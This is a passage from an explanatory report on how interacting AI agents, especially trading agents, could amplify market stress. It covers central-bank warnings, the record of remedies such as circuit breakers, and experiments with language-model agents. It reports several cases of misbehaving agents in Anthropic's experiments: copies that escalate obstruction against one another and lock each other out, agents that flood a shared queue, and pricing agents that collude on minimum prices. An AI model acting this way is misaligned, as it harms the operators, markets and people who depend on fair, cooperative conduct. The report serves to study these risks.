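The Bank of England now applies this reasoning to agents built on modern AI. In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June 2026, its deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden, warned that agents which respond similarly to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress". Her concern did not depend on agents learning from one another. She added that the danger would be greater if the agents' objectives drifted from those their owners had set.

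Breeden also said that trading firms so far mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. In Project Logos, the Bank of England is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The project puts language-model agents in a simulated market. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the Bank cited its simulations in April when it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

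Jonathan Hall sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. In October 2025 he told the same parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no current systemic risk from AI in financial markets, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He returned to the subject in a speech on 11 November 2026, which the Bank's *Speeches* lists as "Principals and Agents". Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, summarised his concerns as collusion between autonomous trading agents, greater volatility and a threat to liquidity, the ready supply of buyers and sellers.

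The committee's November assessment was similar. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the committee considered the use of AI agents in systemically important functions still limited, but warned that trouble could arise even if every agent worked as intended. A survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority found that about 80 per cent of firms that answered the full survey used agents to support human decisions. It also found that 46 per cent had agents that could act within set limits, but only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy.

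These percentages are shares of firms, not of trading accounts, and they are not specific to trading. There seems to be no public count of accounts controlled by language-model agents, and no market disruption up to early December 2026 appears to have been publicly traced to such agents. The database entry *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, classifies Breeden's warning as a plausible future harm. That category fits all of these statements because they are forecasts, though they come from people with good access to banks and trading firms.

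### Which remedies have a record

Hammond and colleagues suggest several rules for safety-critical systems of adaptive agents. Regulators could enforce pauses, the only one of these measures with a long record in markets. They could also make agents return to earlier strategies when behaviour crosses a threshold, control when models update, limit the size and frequency of learning updates, or limit how many agents interact.

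American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the 1987 crash. They did not trigger on 6 May 2010 because only a fall of 20 per cent could halt trading after 2:30 p.m., and the Dow fell by about 9 per cent at most. The best evidence for circuit breakers is the five-second pause in E-mini trading that day, although this evidence rests mainly on timing. The pause can't have slowed the selling program much, since five seconds without trading barely changes a minute's volume. More likely, it helped by giving buyers time to place orders. Within weeks, SEC chair Mary Schapiro (2010) told the Senate that the agency was working with exchanges on pauses for individual shares. Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* described the resulting rule, which halted trading in a share after its price moved 10 per cent or more within five minutes.

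Later experience with trading halts was mixed. Market-wide breakers halted American trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 separate halts in shares and funds made it harder for arbitrageurs to bring prices back into line. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days. The breaker had closed the market early on two of those days, and critics argued that investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. Even a good pause helps mainly when the problem is too little time. If drivers in the two-road game all stayed at home for a day and then resumed with the same strategies and learning rate, the cycle would continue from where it stopped.

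Returning to an earlier strategy can make a failure worse, as it did at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, in 2012. In late July the firm began installing new software on its eight servers but missed one. On 1 August old code on that server began sending unintended orders. According to the SEC, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which activated the old code there too. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The failure was one firm's mistake, not the result of interacting agents, but it shows that a firm cannot rely on an earlier version unless it has checked that the version still works under current conditions.

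Markets offer little or no evidence on whether controlling model updates prevents crashes. Hammond and colleagues suggest enforcing the "(de)synchronisation" of updates, which leaves open whether agents should update together or at different times. Experience with ordinary software favours staggering updates. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which Breeden mentions in another context, disabled millions of computers because it reached them almost simultaneously. Support for limiting how agents learn comes from simple models such as the two-road game, not from markets.

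Financial markets have only partial equivalents of rules that limit the number of agents. Since 2018 the European Union has required exchanges to limit how many orders a member submits for each completed trade, and algorithmic trading firms to have a "kill" function that cancels all their outstanding orders. Breeden raises the possibility of a kill switch for the whole market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. Hammond and colleagues suggest something like congestion pricing, which would charge agents more to take part when a system is crowded. But in a flash crash the market is short of buyers, so a charge that kept them away would make the fall worse.

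## Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers can repeat an experiment with language-model agents as often as their budget allows, which they cannot do with a market crash. They can also compare interacting agents with the same agents working alone, but the experiments published up to late 2026 make this comparison unevenly.

### Committees that deliberate

In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) tested whether discussion among AI agents magnifies small differences instead of correcting mistakes. Committees of five agents discussed a policy question for 20 rounds and then chose one of three options. The 12 scenarios covered subjects such as health, immigration and climate. In each round, every agent read the latest arguments, wrote its own and gave a numerical weight to each option.

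In the main experiment, the researchers removed chance by setting Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to always choose the most likely next word. Exact reruns were identical. They then gave the committee 20 versions of each scenario: the original, ten rewordings and nine formatting changes. They checked by hand that every version kept the same facts, numbers and options. The committees' preferences still moved apart over the rounds, and in many scenarios the final decision depended on the wording.

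To measure this, Shimao and colleagues averaged the five members' preferences after each round, then calculated *D*(*t*), the average distance in round *t* between committees that had received different versions. Their divergence index is the slope of a line fitted to ln *D*(*t*) from round 3 to round 20. If the distance grows exponentially, the slope is its growth rate, much like a Lyapunov exponent. The index was positive in nearly every scenario.

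Shimao and colleagues decline to call this chaos in the mathematical sense, and their caution is justified because a positive index doesn't establish exponential growth. If the distance grew in proportion to the round number, the fitted slope over these rounds would still be about 0.10. In a second experiment, they repeated identical prompts with commercial models on one health scenario, and four committee designs scored between 0.022 and 0.095. Preferences also can't keep separating for long, because the weights on the three options must add up to a fixed total.

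For comparison, the researchers had the agents judge each scenario once, without discussion. Rewording changed some of these decisions too, but discussion usually made the outcome more fragile, especially in scenarios where it was already most fragile. This baseline removes both the other agents and the repetition, and the researchers did not test whether a single agent rereading its own arguments for 20 rounds would drift just as far.

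There is better evidence that the drift is a feedback loop. When agents saw only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15, the index fell in all four scenarios tested, and showing them a single argument lowered it in both scenarios where the researchers tried that. Rereading old arguments apparently carries small differences forward and enlarges them. The model's weights never change, so unless reading a transcript counts as learning, these are agents with fixed rules reacting to each other.

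In the health scenario, varying the agents' roles or models made the committee's decisions harder to reproduce. A committee of identical models without assigned roles had an index of 0.022. The index rose to 0.054 when the members had roles, 0.095 when they ran on different models without roles, and 0.052 when they had both roles and different models. Running agents on different models may still make them less likely to respond in the same way.

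In a follow-up paper, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) disturbed the model's internal state at points where its two most likely next words were nearly tied. This changed the text in 604 of 5,120 trials, compared with none of the 2,560 trials where one word was clearly ahead. They followed 15 of the changed texts to the end of the discussion, and three led to a different decision.

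A single language model can behave chaotically when its output is fed back to it. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) reports a Lyapunov exponent of 0.091 per step in one model with half a billion parameters that received its own continuous output as input. The model's most probable words repeated every seven steps, so someone reading only those words would have seen regular behaviour. This result does not demonstrate the chaos in frontier systems that Hammond and colleagues looked for and did not find in 2025, because the model is very small and ordinary agents exchange text instead of continuous values.

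### Traders in a simulated market

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how individual models trade, then simulated how hundreds of such traders would affect a market. They showed each of three models 108 market situations, three times each, and asked it whether to buy, sell or hold. The situations differed in the recent price change, whether the agent's 300 shares were losing money, and whether there was a bad headline about the company.

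Without a headline, the models behaved very differently from one another. GPT-5.6 Luna ignored prices and never traded. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89 per cent of cases when the price had just fallen 6 per cent and its position was at a loss. Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes bought after a fall if it had just bought its shares, and sometimes sold if it was losing money. With the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini always sold and Luna sold 77 per cent of the time, nearly always selling the whole position.

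The simulated market has one stock, worth $100 a share, and runs for an hour. Other traders buy when the stock is cheap and sell when it is expensive. Each agent decides once every four minutes, using the probabilities measured for its model. The table gives the average largest percentage fall in price when 400 agents all follow the same model. The "outside crash" is a large sale by someone other than the agents, on the scale of the 2010 flash crash.

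| Shock and safeguard | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside crash, no agents | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Outside crash, 400 agents | 9.2 | 17.3 | 10.8 |
| Outside crash, 400 agents, automatic halt or hard limits | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| False headline, no agents | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| False headline, 400 agents | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| False headline, 400 agents, hard limits | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
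| False headline, 400 agents, automatic halt | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

In the outside crash, DeepSeek agents sell because the price has fallen, and their sales lower it further. The agents react to each other by fixed rules, as portfolio insurance programs did in 1987. They can't learn, because their decision probabilities stay the same for the whole hour. Whether agents amplify a crash depends on the model, and testing a single agent can reveal the behaviour that causes the amplification. But the size of the effect depends on how many agents there are and how quickly they act, so such a test can't predict it. When DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the fall reached 35.9 per cent.

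The false headline crashed the market in every run with at least 300 agents, whichever of the three models they used. The crashes were mainly a common response to the headline, because the agents sell on the news even when the price has not moved. Mixing the models did not prevent the crashes, since all three sell on the same headline. Spreading out the agents' decisions helped more. When each agent made decisions at its own interval of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13 per cent of runs, although 600 still did so in 97 per cent.

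Wang and Saxena also had Luna make each decision live after the headline, and the market crashed about as often as before. They treat this as a check on the feedback between sales and later decisions. But Luna is the model whose decisions don't depend on prices, so the check supports the headline result but gives little support to the finding that DeepSeek deepens a crash with an outside cause.

The number of agents needed for a crash depends on how much selling the market can absorb. A market five times deeper crashed in every run with 1,500 agents. There is no count of such agents across all brokers, but Wang and Saxena note that Robinhood, an American broker, had reported about 100 times that many agent-run accounts by September 2026. Those accounts do not all hold the same share or use the same model.

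The simulation also tested a pause like the one American exchanges apply to large stocks. Trading stops if the price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a 5 per cent band around its recent five-minute average. The pause never started in 300 runs with the false headline, because the agents spread their selling over four minutes and the average fell along with the price. It started about twice per run in the outside crash, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall to 12.9 per cent.

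Safeguards outside the language model worked better. The automatic halt froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute, but it also stopped a population of 400 Gemini traders needlessly 2.4 times in an average calm hour. The hard limits capped each agent's position and stopped it trading once it had lost 3 per cent. These limits took effect too late in some headline runs, where agents sold before they had lost anything. When agents sold their shares at a 3 per cent loss instead of stopping, 400 of 450 shocks became collapses of more than half the price, because each wave of sales pushed other agents over their own limits.

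Language-model traders can also steady a market. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gradually replaced random traders with language models that could see an estimate of a share's true value. As the number of language models grew, the price stayed closer to that value. The researchers then gave every agent the same misleading commentary, claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When all the traders were language models, the pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline.

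This is another example of common response, and its effect depends on whether the shared information is correct. Ross and colleagues also found that more capable models traded more alike, even after allowing for their shared reaction to mispricing. That result comes from 21 pairs drawn from only seven models, so it rests on fewer than 21 independent observations.

### A crowded queue and incompatible tasks

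In the market simulation, agents affected one another only through a price. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which the company's Claude models shared computers and other resources. In one, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000.

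Anthropic attributes this to the similarity of agents built on the same model, which would make it a common response. Crowding may have added a feedback loop, since a full queue gives an agent more reason to keep asking. The published account gives figures for a single run and no comparison with more varied agents, which isn't enough evidence to separate the two effects.

In another experiment, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies soon took each other's work for deliberate obstruction and began to obstruct each other in return, with increasing force, as each agent's countermeasures gave the others further reason to escalate.

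Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent shutting the others out or did not end. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, although in some of these one agent locked the others out before relenting.

These agents came closer than the simulated traders to being adaptive, since some changed their approach after working out what the others wanted. But a fixed tendency to retaliate could also produce the escalation. Stable behaviour is not always desirable either. In a pricing game, Anthropic found that competing agents quickly agreed on minimum prices, and matched prices to the penny even when they could not communicate directly.

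### Cycles and tipping points

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports the clearest cycles. Pairs of small models played simple two-choice games for ten rounds. Without messages, 91.5 per cent of the agents running on Qwen 2.5 changed their choice every round, as did 83.2 per cent of those on Granite 3.3. They did this even in a game where one choice always gives the higher payoff, and the two players usually switched together, like the drivers in the two-road game. Letting each player send one sentence before every round cut the average rate of switching across four models from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent.

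This may not be strategic. Lorè and colleagues can't rule out that the models simply tend not to repeat their last answer, which would be a quirk of each agent rather than a result of their interaction. Playing each agent against a recorded partner would have helped to settle this.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested for abrupt shifts in convention. Agents met in random pairs and each chose a letter. They gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last few meetings, but whole populations soon agreed on one letter. The researchers then introduced agents that always used a rival letter, and looked for the smallest share of these agents that would convert everyone else.

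The share of committed agents needed to switch the population's convention ranged from 67 per cent with Llama 2 to 2 per cent with Llama 3, or one agent in a population of 48. With Llama 3.1, one of the two conventions collapsed without any committed agents. For most of the models, the switch had to happen within 30 rounds, so a smaller group might succeed with more time.

Agents with no memory chose evenly between the two letters, yet populations of interacting agents consistently favoured one. Ashery and colleagues traced this bias to how an agent responds to particular sequences of past meetings. A simple test of a single agent would miss it, but a more thorough test, with many invented histories, could have revealed it.

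A newer model also produced abrupt changes. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 20 copies of Claude Opus 4.8 a choice of 16 positions, with one incentive pulling towards position 12 and another towards position 0. Qian had committed in advance to testing a theory that predicted a smooth response to changes in the incentives. Instead, the copies gathered around one position or the other, and when the two were about equally attractive, runs with identical settings could end at either.

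A lone agent that read the same payoff table would also jump to whichever position had the higher payoff, so the jump is weak evidence that interaction matters. The two possible outcomes near the boundary are stronger evidence, because agents received an extra payoff for choosing the same position as their neighbours.

### Recordings and monologues

Li, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, compared live and recorded messages between copies of GPT-2, a 2019 model. One category of output made up about 4 per cent of an agent's replies when it ran alone. The share rose to about 25 per cent when the agent received messages from the other copy, even though the sender hardly ever produced such output.

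Messages recorded from a third copy had a comparable effect, while giving the agent more of its own past text had little effect. So the change requires outside input, but it doesn't require two agents reacting to each other. Li and colleagues show that testing an agent alone can miss important behaviour, but they don't show the kind of instability that theorists study in learning agents.

The broadest study, *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026), gives evidence against runaway divergence. Groups of agents, usually three, talked for 200 to 1,000 rounds with no outside input and usually no set topic, in 73 conditions across ten models. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of their conversations shifted early and then stayed within a narrow range. Thirteen kinds of intervention, including mixing models and adding randomness, did not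 reliably widen that range. A single model conversing with itself levelled off in the same way, so the narrowing probably comes from rereading generated text rather than from interaction.

This is compatible with unstable committees, because a group's vote can flip from one option to another while its arguments stay within a narrow range. But Kong and colleagues also found that separate conversations stayed fairly close in meaning, which is evidence against any general rule that feedback between language models makes small differences grow.

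### Small models and fixed weights

Most of the tests with the best controls used small or old models. The deterministic committees ran on a 7-billion-parameter model, and the experiment with recorded messages used a 124-million-parameter one. Anthropic's experiments on conflicts between agents show that behaviour can change a lot from one model generation to the next, so a result for a small model may not hold for a current one. The experiments with stronger models, such as Anthropic's and Qian's, include fewer of the comparisons needed to identify a cause.

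The settings are also artificial. Wang and Saxena chose how much selling their market could absorb and how often agents would act, and both choices strongly affect the size of a crash. A real trading firm would notice its losses and might switch its agents off.

The largest gap in these experiments is that the models' weights stayed fixed while the agents interacted. Agents could learn from each other only through text they could reread, and the simulated traders had no such text. With no learning rate to lower, the experiments could not test the prediction from the two-road game that slower learning would end a cycle. Testing it would require agents that keep training on the results of their encounters.
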